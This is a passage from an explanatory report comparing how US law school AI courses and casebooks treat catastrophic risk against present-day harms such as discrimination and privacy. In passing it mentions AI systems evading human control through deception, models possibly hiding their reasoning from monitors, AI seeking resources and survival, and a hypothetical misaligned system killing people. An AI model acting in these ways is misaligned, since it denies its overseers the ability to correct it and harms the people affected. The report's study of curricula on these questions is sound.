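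#### The national security class

Jaffer called this class "Nuclear, Bio, and Disinformation" in 2024 and "CBRN, Cybersecurity, and Disinformation" in 2025. The new title adds chemical and radiological weapons, but the class probably spent less time on weapons overall because it now also covered cybersecurity, which had previously shared a class with data privacy. The assigned reading on weapons also fell, from about 40 pages in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and 12 in 2026. These counts exclude President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since all three editions assign the same parts of it.

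The cybersecurity reading changed in a different way, moving from how to protect systems to an account of an attack. The 2025 edition assigned government advice on deploying AI securely and a Google paper on how AI could help defenders. The 2026 edition replaced both with 11 pages of Anthropic's November 2025 report on a cyber-espionage campaign that used AI.

#### Fewer sessions, but a binding law

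The previous section's broad rule counts classes on extreme risks, law for frontier models, and companies' safety commitments. Under that rule, the George Mason course had five qualifying classes in 2024, four in 2025 and three in 2026, a fall from 38% to 23% of its classes. Whether the class on the EU's AI Act qualifies is debatable in every edition, and including it would add one to each count.

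The fall in the number of qualifying classes is less significant than it looks. In 2024 and 2025, one of them was an introduction that counted only because students read the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. Others covered the Bletchley Declaration, the G7's code of conduct and voluntary promises by companies. All of these were gone by 2026, but that year the instructors added 13 pages of SB 53, a binding California statute on transparency in frontier AI, to one class on the subject.

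The statement and the declaration disappeared along with the classes that included them, and the syllabus gives no reason. The instructors may have decided that extinction deserved less attention, or they may have needed the time for court decisions and state laws.

Page counts for 2026 show a similar pattern. Excluding the EU class, which has no page counts, the readings total 500 pages. Weapons, the cyber-espionage campaign, SB 53 and the executive order's section on powerful models account for 45 pages, or 9%. The three classes on present-day harms account for 133 pages, or 27%.

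#### Loss of control

No edition has a class on loss of control or on AGI, though all three list technologies that "approach" AGI among the ethical issues students will have a chance to consider, in almost the same words each year. The reading closest to loss of control is probably the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which includes models that could evade human control through deception. The class on war also assigns a Gizmodo article, "The Killer AI That Wasn't", about an Air Force drone that was said to have turned on its operator in a simulation that never took place. On the previous section's scale, weapons uplift would score 2 in each edition and loss of control 1.

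#### From commentary to court rulings

The classes on present-day harms changed in substance as well as number. In 2024, Jaffer assigned articles on bias and jobs from IBM, McKinsey, Axios and two business schools. By 2025 students were reading a court order in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about discrimination by hiring software, and complaints filed against chatbot companies. By 2026 judges had ruled in more of these disputes, and their rulings replaced several of the complaints on the syllabus. One ruling concerned Character Technologies' liability for its chatbot, and another dismissed a defamation claim against OpenAI.

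A law professor can do much more with a ruling than with an article about bias, because students can distinguish the ruling's facts, attack its reasoning and predict how another court would decide. Catastrophic risks have led to statutes and company reports, but by their nature they have led to few judgments. A course built around cases will therefore tend to give more time to present-day harms.

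### Large-scale harm in an ordinary class on liability

Catastrophic risk can also enter a course as one reading in a class on something else. Henderson's *Artificial Intelligence, Law, & Public Policy* (2024), taught at Princeton that autumn, had 12 sessions, and none of their titles mentions catastrophe. The class on liability required a primer from RAND, a research organisation, on how US tort law would apply to large-scale damage from AI. It also assigned *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 case brought by two people who had picked and eaten poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia. Students could consider who pays when someone relies on bad information, both when two people are harmed and when the result is a disaster.

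Another session, on national security, had students compare approval before release with monitoring afterwards. Its one reading on biological attacks, a RAND study of how much AI helped people plan them, was optional. The questions for a session on antitrust and labour were what could "constrain concentration of power under increased automation", and whether the law should try. Its readings covered Amazon, rent-setting software, automation and a union agreement on AI voices, so students mostly studied power in markets and workplaces.

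Extreme risk and power concentration appear in a quarter of the Princeton course if all three sessions count, or 8%, the same share as George Mason's, if only the national security session does. A single edition of the course can't show change over time, but it does show that a search of session titles would miss the primer on large-scale damage.

### New courses and new wording

A law school can change what it teaches by adding a course, even if its existing courses stay the same. In spring 2026, Harvard Law School offered *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), aimed at students planning to work on technology. That autumn, the description of its *Digital Governance* seminar (2026) still concentrated on privacy, profiling, automated decisions and disinformation. Students could come away with very different ideas of AI governance depending on which course they took.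 Comparing only editions of the seminar would miss the frontier course.

Recent courses can be about subjects other than catastrophic risk. The description of Columbia Law School's *The Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, lists duty of care, ownership, human rights and regulatory design. Some recent syllabi also come from older courses. In *Artificial Intelligence Law & Policy*, Lin (2024) traces his seminar in Taiwan back to 2017.

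A reworded course description is the weakest evidence that a course has changed. Harvard Kennedy School has published two undated descriptions of DPI-681, a course on generative AI and policy. In one, generative AI "promises to reshape" how people work and learn, and in the other it "is reshaping" them. Both list education, healthcare, media and scientific innovation as subjects. The difference in wording probably reflects the technology's spread, and it gives no reason to think that students did anything different in class.

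Descriptions that name extreme scenarios need the same caution. Harvard University's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government seminar (GOV 94OL), covered how law and policy should "prepare for superintelligence". But it examined automation in the legal system, higher education and work, where present-day harms are already a concern. The seminar may have discussed superintelligence at length or mentioned it only as background.

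The description of DPI-685, Harvard Kennedy School's introductory course on AI governance, is more informative. It lists CBRN and other frontier risks and presents technical evaluations as governance tools. Students are expected to write "actionable governance proposals". The course therefore has the material for serious policy work on catastrophic risk, but the description has no date or session list and doesn't show whether the proposals had to address those risks.

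Some course descriptions for autumn 2026 name the long-term questions more explicitly than any of these. The Kennedy School's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (2026), as listed by the Harvard Graduate School of Design, covers topics from short-term governance to the challenges of a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Columbia University's *Algorithmic Republic* (2026) introduces AI policy through the debate between "boomers", who expect prosperity, and "doomers", who fear that AI may kill everyone.

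Other course descriptions for the same term do not mention catastrophic risk. *AI Ethics & Policy* (Biddle, 2026), a Georgia Tech course, lists injustice, human rights violations, privacy harms and threats to democracy as risks. The LBJ School's *AI, Innovation, and Tech Policy* (2026) focuses on how AI will change innovation across industries. These examples are too few, and depend too much on which schools publish descriptions, to estimate a national share. But courses whose descriptions leave out catastrophic risk were still easy to find in late 2026.

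### What probably caused the changes

Dates can rule out an event as the cause of a change to a course if the change came first, but they can't prove that the event was the cause. A law and a new session may appear in the same year for separate reasons, so the strongest evidence is a reading about the event itself or an explanation from the instructor.

Even the dates in syllabi need checking. The 2026 George Mason syllabus assigns a law firm's article for a class in April but dates the article August 2026. The article's web address shows that it came out a year earlier.

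#### Laws and court rulings

New laws are the best-supported cause of the changes. In 2024 the George Mason course had no class on state regulation. In spring 2025 it had one, which relied largely on law firms' summaries of acts such as Colorado's. By 2026 it had two, and the readings included the text of the Colorado, Texas and California acts. The instructors also assigned the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, first as a pending bill and then as a federal law. They told students to expect updates because AI law and policy were developing fast.

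The same thing happens on a smaller scale during a term. Open Casebook's public change log for an AI law collection shows that in early 2026 the editor replaced readings, including an older item on European liability rules, and added a Senate bill that would let victims sue AI companies. These changes concern liability for AI harms in general, so they show that legislation changes reading lists but don't show that it moves them towards catastrophic risk.

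Changes in federal policy may also have removed material. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025. A year later, the George Mason course had dropped the companies' voluntary commitments to the Biden White House and added Trump's orders and AI action plan. The change of president is a plausible cause given the timing, but the instructors kept parts of the revoked order, including as the main legal text for the 2026 class on weapons.

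#### Incidents

In one clear case, an incident changed the reading list for an existing session. Anthropic published its cyber-espionage report on 13 November 2025, and the George Mason class discussed it on 16 March 2026. Present-day harms had a similar effect. The class on intimate images assigned a news article published nine days before the course began.

#### New models

ChatGPT clearly influenced these courses. In his first class of 2024, Jaffer assigned explanations of how ChatGPT and other language models work. It is harder to connect any later model with a session on catastrophic risk. More capable models may have made instructors take the danger more seriously, or may only have given them better examples of copyright disputes and chatbot harms, and the dates fit both explanations.

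#### Instructors

A course's content can depend more on who teaches it than on the year. In autumn 2025, James Gatto taught George Mason's course under the same number and nearly the same title as in the spring. *Emerging Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Gatto, 2025) lists classes on training data, copyright, ownership and privacy, and had students write a company policy on using AI. Its preliminary schedule has nothing on CBRN weapons or frontier models. National security returned in spring 2026, when Ferraro and Jaffer taught the course again, so someone who compared only the spring and autumn 2025 syllabi might wrongly conclude that the school had lost interest in the subject.

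Ferraro's arrival also complicates the comparison between 2024 and 2025. He may have suggested the new classes on harms, or Jaffer may have planned them already.

#### Funding and student demand

A grant helped create at least one course, Rutgers University's *AI Ethics & Law* (2025). The course began as an honours seminar and credits a 2024 university grant for innovative teaching, which was not tied to catastrophic risk. Organisations concerned with the future of AI have supported teaching more directly. Open Casebook's *A template syllabus*, meant for courses on AI risks, thanks the Legal Priorities Project for encouraging and informing it. This shows support for writing the template, but showing that the support changed teaching would require finding instructors who adopted the template and would not otherwise have covered the subject.

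Student demand is a plausible explanation but has the least evidence. By 2024 most students had probably used a chatbot, and many must have wanted to know how the law applied to it. The George Mason course stayed at 10 to 20 students throughout, but enrollment doesn't show how many tried to get in. Waiting lists would show whether students wanted more courses on AI, but a school would have to ask students to learn whether they wanted a session on loss of control or another one on copyright.

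## Courses that put present-day harms first, and their instructors' reasons

A course puts present-day harms first if most of its required sessions and graded work concern them. Casebooks are a useful place to look for this emphasis because instructors who adopt one also adopt many of its author's decisions about what to cover. Two casebook authors, Margot Kaminski of the University of Colorado and Margaret Hu of William & Mary, described their choices in a discussion with other teachers of AI law. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove took part and published excerpts in *Teaching AI Law* (2026).

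### Two casebooks

Kaminski wrote *Artificial Intelligence Law* with Paul Ohm of Georgetown and Andrew Selbst of UCLA. The first edition is dated 2027, but instructors have taught from drafts for several years. Hu's *AI Law and Policy* came out in July 2025 and has 1,110 pages. Both books have five parts.

| Part | *Artificial Intelligence Law* | *AI Law and Policy* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated decisions about people | Theory and concepts |
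| 2 | Physical harms, for example from self-driving cars and medical devices | Statutes and regulatory frameworks |
| 3 | Generative AI, including copyright and free speech | Constitutional and public law |
| 4 | Data privacy | Private law |
| 5 | How to regulate AI, and new technologies in general | The future of AI law and policy |

Kaminski and her co-authors mostly start from AI's effects on people, while Hu starts from branches of law. Kaminski said that each part of her book begins with cases and statutes that are relevant to AI but not specific to it, and ends with rules written for AI. Technical primers throughout the book explain the systems.

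Her outline doesn't mention frontier AI or catastrophic risk. Either topic would most likely come up in the last part, probably as a test of general ideas about regulation. But the outline is only a few sentences long, and a chapter on frontier models could also fit under generative AI.

The book grew out of a course that Ohm first taught in autumn 2023. In January 2024, Kaminski, Ohm and Selbst (2026) posted his topics and readings on their website, also called *Artificial Intelligence Law*, to help other professors prepare courses. They warned that the list was "full of choices that Paul will do differently". Alicia Solow-Niederman, another participant in Solove's discussion, taught her first version of the course from that list before the book had a publisher, and later tried out the draft casebook.

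Present-day harms appear early and often in the 28 chapter titles of Hu's *AI Law and Policy* (Aspen Publishing, 2025). Algorithmic discrimination is chapter 4 and data privacy is chapter 6, and there are later chapters on deepfakes in elections, worker protections, consumer and financial protections, and defamation. No title mentions frontier AI, catastrophe or extinction. The closest are the last three, "Remedies and Preventive Measures", "National Security" and "Humanity and Sustainability".

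That final title probably doesn't refer to human survival. Hu's shorter book, *Introduction to AI Law and Policy*, ends with a chapter of the same name, and Aspen Publishing's description of the book ends its list of topics with the future of AI labour, research and energy policy. In cutting the book to 11 chapters, Hu kept discrimination, transparency and privacy but left out the national security chapter. She didn't single out national security, since she also left out nearly everything on statutes, constitutional law and private law, including consumer protection.

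The national security chapter comes 27th out of 28, so it is easy to drop when a term runs short. However, the publisher describes the chapters as modular, so an instructor could teach it in the second week. William & Mary's *Margaret Hu releases leading casebook on AI and law* (2025) reports that law school courses have adopted the book, but doesn't specify how many courses or which chapters they use.

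Solow-Niederman said there is "just no one way to teach this topic", even for instructors with the same materials. She compared her course to a three-legged stool whose legs are the technology, current law, and what the law could and should be. An instructor could cover loss of control under the third, because students there can design rules that no legislature has passed.

### Courses on governance and compliance

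Businesses also use the term "AI governance" for managing their own use of AI, so a course with that title may not cover catastrophic risk. Florida State University College of Law's *AI Governance, Risk Management, and Compliance* describes a course on governance in this business sense. Students begin with the duties of company boards and the disclosures that securities law requires. They then study risks to a business, including intellectual property, vendors, data privacy, cybersecurity and reputation. Finally, they learn to design and audit compliance policies, in general and for industries such as health care, finance, aviation and energy.

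"Risk" in this course mostly means risk to the company. A biased hiring tool matters because it could bring a lawsuit or bad publicity. This approach covers many present-day harms, since the people affected can sue or complain to a regulator. It works poorly for catastrophic risk, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, no matter how many people it harms. A class on public utilities could still cover an attack on the power grid, but the course description doesn't mention one.

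Santa Clara's law school launched an AI governance course in spring 2026, taught by Linsey Krolik and Lydia de la Torre. The announcement, Santa Clara Law's *NEW Course* (2025), lists risk management, bias, privacy, ethics and misuse. "Misuse" could mean voice-cloning scams or help with biological weapons, so a coder should mark whether the course covers weapons uplift as unclear. The course also appears in Santa Clara Law's *Privacy Law Certificate Courses Spring 2026* (2026), which suggests that privacy is a substantial part of it.

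Unit titles in the University of Houston's autumn 2026 course could mislead someone searching for material on existential risk. The instructors, Levine and Todd (2026), named one two-class unit in *Artificial Intelligence* after Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence punishes people who did not help create it. The first class covers privacy, manipulation, opacity and bias. The second assigns a magazine article on the thought experiment, alongside readings on care robots, chatbot romances, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons.

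The last unit is called "Skynet Smiles", after the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Its readings are the ethical principles that US defence and intelligence agencies published in 2020 and the EU AI Act's exceptions for law enforcement and national security. Existential risk would score 1 on the scale used earlier.

Intellectual property takes up six of the roughly 22 Houston classes that introduce new material, and the EU's AI Act takes up another four. Much of the course therefore doesn't cover catastrophic risk, discrimination or consumer deception. A low share of classes on one group of risks is poor evidence of a high share on the other.

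### A model curriculum

In *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025), Weuts, Bleher and colleagues propose a 17-week course that combines technology, law and ethics. They want every module to deal explicitly with justice, equity and inclusion. They work at universities in Europe, China and the Philippines, so their proposal adds a view from outside the well-known US schools.

Technical foundations and "operational challenges" get three weeks each, and law and regulation gets two. The operational module sorts failures into five types: bad data, badly specified goals, poor performance in new conditions, misuse or overtrust by people, and weak oversight. The example of bad data is Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool, which was trained mostly on data from male applicants and learned to mark down female candidates. For badly specified goals, Weuts and colleagues use a medical model that associated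 asthma with a lower risk of death from pneumonia. Doctors had been treating asthma patients more aggressively, and the model attributed the effect of that treatment to the disease.

The same classification includes ideas central to the debate about loss of control. In the category for poor performance in new conditions, Weuts and colleagues discuss instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. In the category for weak oversight, they cite research suggesting that models might learn to hide their reasoning from people who monitor it.

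The designers treat these as operational failures, in the same group as a faulty hiring tool. Students can see that a system may do serious damage without malice, by pursuing the goal it was given. But they might not see why some failures would be much harder to correct than others. The planned activities for those three weeks are bias audits and scenario analysis. An instructor could choose a loss-of-control scenario, but the semester plan doesn't require one.

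### A seminar on extinction that moved to the present

A course can also begin with catastrophic risk and spend most of its time on present-day harms. In autumn 2023, Salomé Viljoen, an assistant professor at Michigan Law, taught a mini-seminar called "Does AI Pose an Existential Threat to Humanity?" *Michigan Law Mini-seminar Considers AI Doomerism and Technology Risk* (Weir, 2025) describes how it developed.

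The seminar opened with the alignment problem, the difficulty of making a powerful AI system pursue goals compatible with human survival. Viljoen illustrates it with a system designed to eliminate traffic congestion in Ann Arbor, where the law school is. If nobody properly constrains the goal, the system might kill everyone in the city as the most complete solution. People from neighbouring Ypsilanti might then move in, so it might kill everyone in south-east Michigan, and so on.

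The class then covered AI's effects on the environment and energy infrastructure, followed by racial and sexual discrimination, labour law and other areas. Viljoen assigned news articles, proposed US regulations and analyses of existing EU law.

She told Weir that she wanted students to take the alignment problem seriously as "one way to conceive of the risk of AI". But she also described AI as "a real technology that exists right now" and wanted to move from the theoretical to "the immediate and the material", so that students would have other ways to think about AI's drawbacks and benefits. She wanted them to see that lawyers will regulate AI and that people can choose how it develops.

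Viljoen's reason for putting present-day harms first was mainly about what lawyers can do. In her telling of the traffic example, only whoever designed the goal could have prevented the deaths. A dispute about labour law or energy involves employers, unions, utilities and regulators, and students can argue about what each should have to do. She did not say that extinction was impossible or that discussing it was a waste of time.

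However, that difference comes partly from the example. The same scenario could include a regulator who required tests, an insurer who refused cover or a city that had to approve the system. Weir doesn't mention any class work on such rules for misaligned AI, though the regulatory readings may have included some. A coder who went by the title would count the whole seminar as teaching on existential risk, even though most of the subjects Weir lists are present-day ones.

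### Why instructors choose this emphasis

Viljoen gave her reasons directly. For most of the other courses, the reasons come from shorter remarks, or a reader has to infer them from the content.

#### There are cases and statutes to teach

Kaminski and colleagues state this reason most clearly. They think AI law has developed enough for a conventional lecture course with a final exam, and their book emphasises "cases, statutes, and rules" over theory and law review articles.

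Instructors who consider the field less mature may also teach existing law. In *AI, Technology, and the Law*, Bambauer and Villasenor (2024) told their students at the University of Florida that AI law was "still constructing its foundation". Their course still surveyed American law, and they gave the breadth of law related to AI as the reason. The University of Texas's *The Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a course on consumer protection, competition and content moderation, which all had plenty of law before ChatGPT. Boston University's *Regulatory Law Courses* lists an Artificial Intelligence Law course in which students study how existing doctrines apply to AI and how those doctrines might change.

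A course that follows the law will concentrate on present-day harms if the law does. Kolt (2024) argued that proposals such as the EU's AI Act mainly target immediate risks and neglect broader, longer-term ones. Since then, however, statutes such as California's SB 53 have given instructors some law on frontier AI to teach.

This reason is about what makes good teaching material, so an instructor can accept it and still believe that catastrophic risk is the more important subject. Someone who wants such an instructor to add a session on catastrophic risk will therefore probably have more success offering a statute and a set of facts than arguing about the probability of extinction.

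#### Graduates will need it at work

Oliver Roberts, who teaches AI and law at several law schools, makes the career argument in Bloomberg Government's *Law Schools Must Move Faster on Teaching AI in Legal Practice* (2026). He expects lawyers to increasingly advise clients on buying and deploying AI, and on privacy, discrimination, employment and consumer protection. He argues that even students who never specialise in AI law will meet these questions in ordinary cases. Roberts also runs the company Wickard.ai, so he may have a commercial interest in the demand for AI training, but his list of subjects closely matches what many of these courses cover.

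Course materials also suggest that preparing students for jobs is a reason for this focus. H2O's *AI and the Law* (2024) is a free online textbook for lawyers and compliance officers. Its assignments through the term prepare students to write an AI compliance plan for a future corporation. Santa Clara Law presents its new AI courses as "timely, practical exposure to AI-related legal issues". The Florida State description doesn't mention careers, but the course's designers probably had jobs in mind. It covers board duties, vendor risk and compliance audits, which are close to the work of a company lawyer.

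The career argument is strong for a student who will join a law firm or a company's legal department. It is weaker at a policy school, where more students expect to write rules than to follow them. It is also some reason to teach about frontier AI, because developers of the most capable models need lawyers.

#### The harms have already happened

When a harm is well documented, a class can start from agreed facts. Levine and Todd use the Federal Trade Commission's case against Rite Aid to show "what happens when AI deployment goes wrong". The regulator alleged that the pharmacy chain's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Students can ask what the company should have tested, whom the errors affected and whether the remedy was adequate. In a class on loss of control over AI, they might spend much of the hour arguing about whether it could happen.

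Weuts and colleagues use documented failures for similar purposes, listing the Amazon tool and COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, as introductory case studies. According to the investigation they cite, COMPAS was much more likely to wrongly label Black defendants as high-risk than white ones. They also give a moral reason for their emphasis, arguing that AI ethics courses pay too little attention to historical injustice and the power structures behind technology, and that teaching should include the experiences of the most marginalised groups.

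Instructors have good reason to teach well-documented harms, but the amount of documentation is a poor measure of a harm's importance. Society can collect many examples of biased hiring because each one leaves the courts and the economy intact. For a catastrophe, there may be only near misses and laboratory results until it is too late to act, so an instructor who waits for equally good evidence will never teach the worst cases.

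#### Many of the questions are old

Solove described AI technologies as "old and new". They have existed in some form for decades, and scholars discussed many of the resulting problems under different names. Ryan Calo, who has written an essay on warnings of extinction from AI, told the group he was unsure whether AI raises different questions from other technologies. He alluded to the "law of the horse", lawyers' name for a subject that merely collects all the rules about one thing. He said people may still want animal law even if there is no law of the horse.

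If AI mostly raises old questions, students gain more from studying privacy, product liability and free speech than from a separate body of theory about AI. That knowledge will also remain useful when a particular model or statute becomes obsolete. Kaminski's casebook fits this view because it covers general law first and AI-specific rules afterwards.

However, Solove also said that AI "changes scale" and "changes power", and he wanted teachers to pay attention to what is new as well as what is old. Both changes matter greatly for catastrophic risk. Lawyers have long dealt with people who help a criminal or sell a dangerous product. A model that could give the same dangerous help to thousands of people at once raises a familiar question of responsibility, but the damage may far exceed what any defendant could pay.

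#### Instructors teach what they research

None of these instructors said they chose topics to match their own research, so this reason is an inference. The match is easy to see at Georgetown. Georgetown Law's *Artificial Intelligence* page highlights faculty work published between 2014 and 2019 on biased algorithms, copyright, machine learning, online platforms, human review of automated decisions and liability for autonomous machines. None of it is mainly about catastrophic risk. In 2024–25, the school's main course on AI and the law covered professional judgement, government enforcement, companies' predictions about consumers, and generated text and images.

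Ohm, who co-wrote the casebook, also co-wrote the article on machine learning, which came out in 2017, six years before he first taught AI law. Professors who have written about a subject already know its cases and can answer students' questions, which must save them a lot of preparation for a new course.

The match could have other explanations. A professor's interests may lead them both to write about discrimination and to teach it, and a school may hire someone to teach a subject it already wants covered. Research on present-day harms also doesn't always limit a professor to that subject. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2022) studied rules that try to prevent harms before they happen, and argued that treating AI harms as "risks" is a choice with consequences. That work could easily support a class on frontier AI. Georgetown also offered a separate course on AI and national security,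 so the school as a whole may have covered more than its highlighted research suggests.

A shortage of teaching materials may strengthen the effect. In *Law & AI (Missing Textbook)*, Sag writes that the field has no great textbooks yet and offers instructors short readings to fill the gaps, including some on copyright and AI training. Professors who have to assemble a course from scattered texts will naturally start with those they know or have written themselves.

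### Criticism and replies

#### Officials who miss large-scale risk

Michele Neitz, a visiting professor at the University of San Francisco's law school, worries about what lawyers learn because so many become government officials. In *Michele Neitz*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, she writes that many attorneys have little sense of AI's "capacity for large-scale risk". She fears policymakers are therefore not fully aware of the danger.

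Neitz blames the legal profession's focus on using AI for research and writing. She doesn't criticise courses on bias or privacy, and her complaint applies most directly to schools whose only teaching on AI is how to use it in legal practice. Students who have studied Hu's casebook have at least learned how governments regulate AI.

Her worry can also apply to courses that put present-day harms first, though. An official who has studied only discrimination and privacy may know how to write a testing requirement but not which dangerous capabilities a frontier developer should test for. Defenders of these courses could reply that the legal tools carry over, since audits, disclosure duties and liability rules work similarly whatever the risk. Viljoen's aim of training lawyers to set "the social rules" for AI fits that reply. The reply is plausible, but someone would have to test how well students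 apply what they learned in such a course to a frontier AI problem. Neitz does not compare officials with different training.

#### Law that lags behind the technology

Courts decide disputes after harm has occurred, often years later, so a course built on their decisions tends to describe older systems. Roberts complains that AI teaching can go out of date from month to month, while law schools rely on slow committees to approve new courses. He mainly wants students to learn to use current tools, and he criticises schools that offer only ethics warnings and policy or regulation discussions. His remedy might make courses more up to date without adding anything on catastrophic risk.

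The Houston syllabus shows how quickly course materials can age. For autumn 2026, Levine and Todd listed the terms and conditions of Bard, a chatbot that Google had renamed Gemini in early 2024. They also planned to "establish" that the federal government is focused on algorithmic discrimination "first and foremost", although the same unit ends with President Trump's 2025 order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI and his action plan for winning the AI race. The instructors warned that readings would change, so students may have received newer ones.

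Online materials are easier to keep current. On 7 February 2026, the editor of an AI law collection on Open Casebook removed a law firm's review of trends for 2025, according to the site's change log. A week later the editor added newer guides to choosing AI tools and an article on privacy policies. New readings can fix an outdated example, but they won't help with a risk that the course has no session on.

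Calo had a different answer to the problem of lag. He said legislators deliberately wrote some laws in open terms, such as the one giving the Federal Trade Commission power over "unfair or deceptive" practices. The commission had just announced an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI under a statute much older than either company. Students who understand such a law can apply it to systems that don't exist yet.

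Open wording helps with new kinds of conduct, but less with irreversible harm. A regulator might use the law before a disaster if a developer misled the public about its safety measures. If the developer had been honest and the model still helped someone cause mass death, a finding of unfairness afterwards would achieve little. In her 2022 article, Kaminski observed that harms which have not yet occurred arguably present challenges for the traditional model of liability. Kolt's answer is "algorithmic preparedness", a set of five forward-looking principles for writing regulations. A course that included them would have to spend some time on rules that no court has tested.

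#### What students think

Neitz and Roberts, both teachers, don't report any students complaining that a course neglected catastrophic risk. Roberts says students often know more about current AI products than their law schools do, which might make them impatient with old readings but doesn't show that they want a class on loss of control. These are only two teachers' opinions, and neither is about a particular course that puts present-day harms first, so they are weak evidence of how many people who have taken or taught such a course would object to its emphasis.

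## Courses that put catastrophic risk first, and their instructors' reasons

A course puts catastrophic risk first if its instructors organise it around preventing or responding to a catastrophe. Kevin Frazier wrote a template for such a course while he was an assistant professor at St. Thomas University's law school in Miami. The template is public and very detailed, but there is little sign of other instructors using it. Lawrence Lessig and Jack Goldsmith taught a course of this kind at Harvard Law School in autumn 2025. Most of the public information about it comes from the law school's own news site.

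### Frazier's template

Frazier put the template on H2O, the platform behind Open Casebook, so other instructors could copy and alter it. He designed it for a 16-week semester, mainly for law students, who need no previous knowledge of AI. In his introduction on Open Casebook, he says the course begins with the "potentially catastrophic consequences" of developing AI without adequate rules. Students then study specific risks and finish with the tools they could use to steer AI's development. He wants to train "AI emergency planners", people who can respond to a crisis calmly and thoroughly.

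H2O's *Regulating AI*, the casebook that contains the template, orders its sections differently from the way he describes. It opens with background on AI, and students then work through five areas of law before they reach the first threat. A later section covers attempts to regulate comparable technologies.

| Section | Classes | Example of class work |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of law | Speech, administrative law, international law, liability, contracts | Design a government agency for AI |
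| Threat 1: control problem | Technical causes, alignment, power-seeking and "enfeeblement" (people losing abilities they hand over to machines) | Analyse who could reduce the threat, and how |
| Threat 2: information disruption | Misinformation, disinformation, cyberattacks | Apply a First Amendment ruling to a possible AI law |
| Threat 3: institutional instability | Institutions, autocracy, international order | Advise the White House on keeping public trust |

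The template is undated, but Frazier probably wrote most of it between late September 2023 and July 2024, before there was any American statute on frontier AI to assign. The section on legal fields, H2O's *AI and specific areas of law*, includes an article from 26 September 2023. Frazier also thanks the Legal Priorities Project, which had become the Institute for Law & AI by the time Frazier (2024) updated his CV that July.

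#### How students earn their grade

An "AI safety project" makes up 60% of the grade. It consists of a literature review (15%), a memo to an official who could act on the student's proposal (30%) and a ten-minute pitch (15%). Threat exercises make up 25%, participation 10% and a five-minute news briefing 5%.

In a threat exercise, the student writes a memo of two to four pages that answers four questions:

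1. What makes the threat more or less likely?
2. Who could change those factors?
3. What could they do, and what are the legal basis and the barriers?
4. How could someone get them to do it?

A student writing about loss of control might start with how much access companies give their AI agents and choose a state legislature as the actor. She would then have to explain what power the legislature has to limit that access, what constitutional objections it would face, and what might persuade it to act.

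The third question includes the legal basis and barriers, which makes this an exercise for lawyers. In H2O's *Threat 1*, where students practise the method in groups, Frazier's instructions omit the legal basis and barriers. An instructor who used only this version would have students discuss what someone should do about misaligned AI without asking whether anyone has the authority to do it.

Students must write about at least two threats, and only their two best marks count. The project can be about any "short- or long-term risk". A student could therefore write the project on biased hiring and the two exercises on disinformation and institutions, and never do graded work on loss of control. On the scale used earlier, loss of control would score 2 even in this course.

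Parts of the template are unfinished. Four of the five areas of law have no exercise, and one exercise on institutions depends on an article that is missing from its reading list. Frazier told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that the syllabus was "a perpetual work in progress". An instructor using it would have to fill these gaps and replace many of the readings, since all four required readings on liability date from 2015 or earlier.

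#### Who used it

Frazier hoped to "spark a wave of legal education" on AI risks. He asked instructors who used the template to publish their versions and join an email list, which he had not yet launched. In *Kevin Frazier*, LawAI calls his work "the first open-source Law and AI syllabus" and says he supplemented it with recorded lectures. Neither LawAI nor VentureBeat names a course that adopted the template.

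Frazier may well have used some of the template, because his CV lists St. Thomas's first course on law and AI among those he joined the school to teach. The template is good evidence of how he and his collaborators thought such a course should look, but not of what students have studied.

### Frazier's move to Texas

In summer 2025 Frazier moved to Austin to direct a new AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas. Texas Law's *Building the AI Future* (2025) quotes him as saying that the school was creating "something new and transformative".

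His emphasis has changed a great deal. In the template, he wanted students to find a role in "reducing the odds of catastrophic risks". By June 2026, he had told Seeligson (2026), in *Rewriting the Rules*, that the Texas programme wanted policy that "embraces AI innovation" instead of "trying to slow AI down to the speed of the law". The programme collects examples of beneficial uses of AI, and its student fellows survey start-ups in Austin and advise on how the Texas legislature could lead on AI innovation. According to Texas Law's *Kevin Frazier*, he researches regulation that would "accelerate AI adoption and diffusion".

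Kevin Frazier's emphasis began to change before he moved. Lawfare's *Kevin Frazier on Prioritizing AI Research* introduces him as co-director of the Center for Law and AI Risk, but the paper he discussed in it called for international AI research, "Not Regulations". In an April 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, he argued for "designing for opportunity" as well as guarding against risk. That July, an article listed in National Law Review's *Kevin Frazier* warned of "The Perils of Premature AI Regulation".

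Frazier still works on frontier AI. A podcast episode from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, covered a proposal by Frazier and a co-author for a voluntary system in which the US government would "kick the tires" of frontier models, and why the executive branch lacks clear authority to make such checks mandatory. He may now think catastrophe is less likely, or that testing and rapid adoption are a better response to it than restrictive laws. His statements about the Texas programme fit either explanation, so they are stronger evidence of a change in emphasis than of a change in how dangerous he thinks AI is.

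### Harvard's course on national security contingencies

Lessig and Goldsmith's course, *Legal Architecture for AI National Security Contingencies*, was about two kinds of threat. In what Lessig calls "bad man" threats, people use AI for terrible purposes, such as making biological weapons, disrupting economies or committing fraud on a huge scale. The "runaway threat" is that people may be unable to control superintelligent systems. The two kinds match weapons uplift and loss of control fairly closely, although AI-assisted fraud is also a present-day harm.

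According to Harvard Law Today, the instructors built the course around three areas of law: cybersecurity, lawful government surveillance, and officials' powers to prepare for and respond to a crisis. Lawyers developed all three before chatbots existed, so students could start from existing law. For example, if someone seemed to be asking an AI model for help with a dangerous virus, students could ask when the government may monitor that person and what officials could order if they thought an attack was close.

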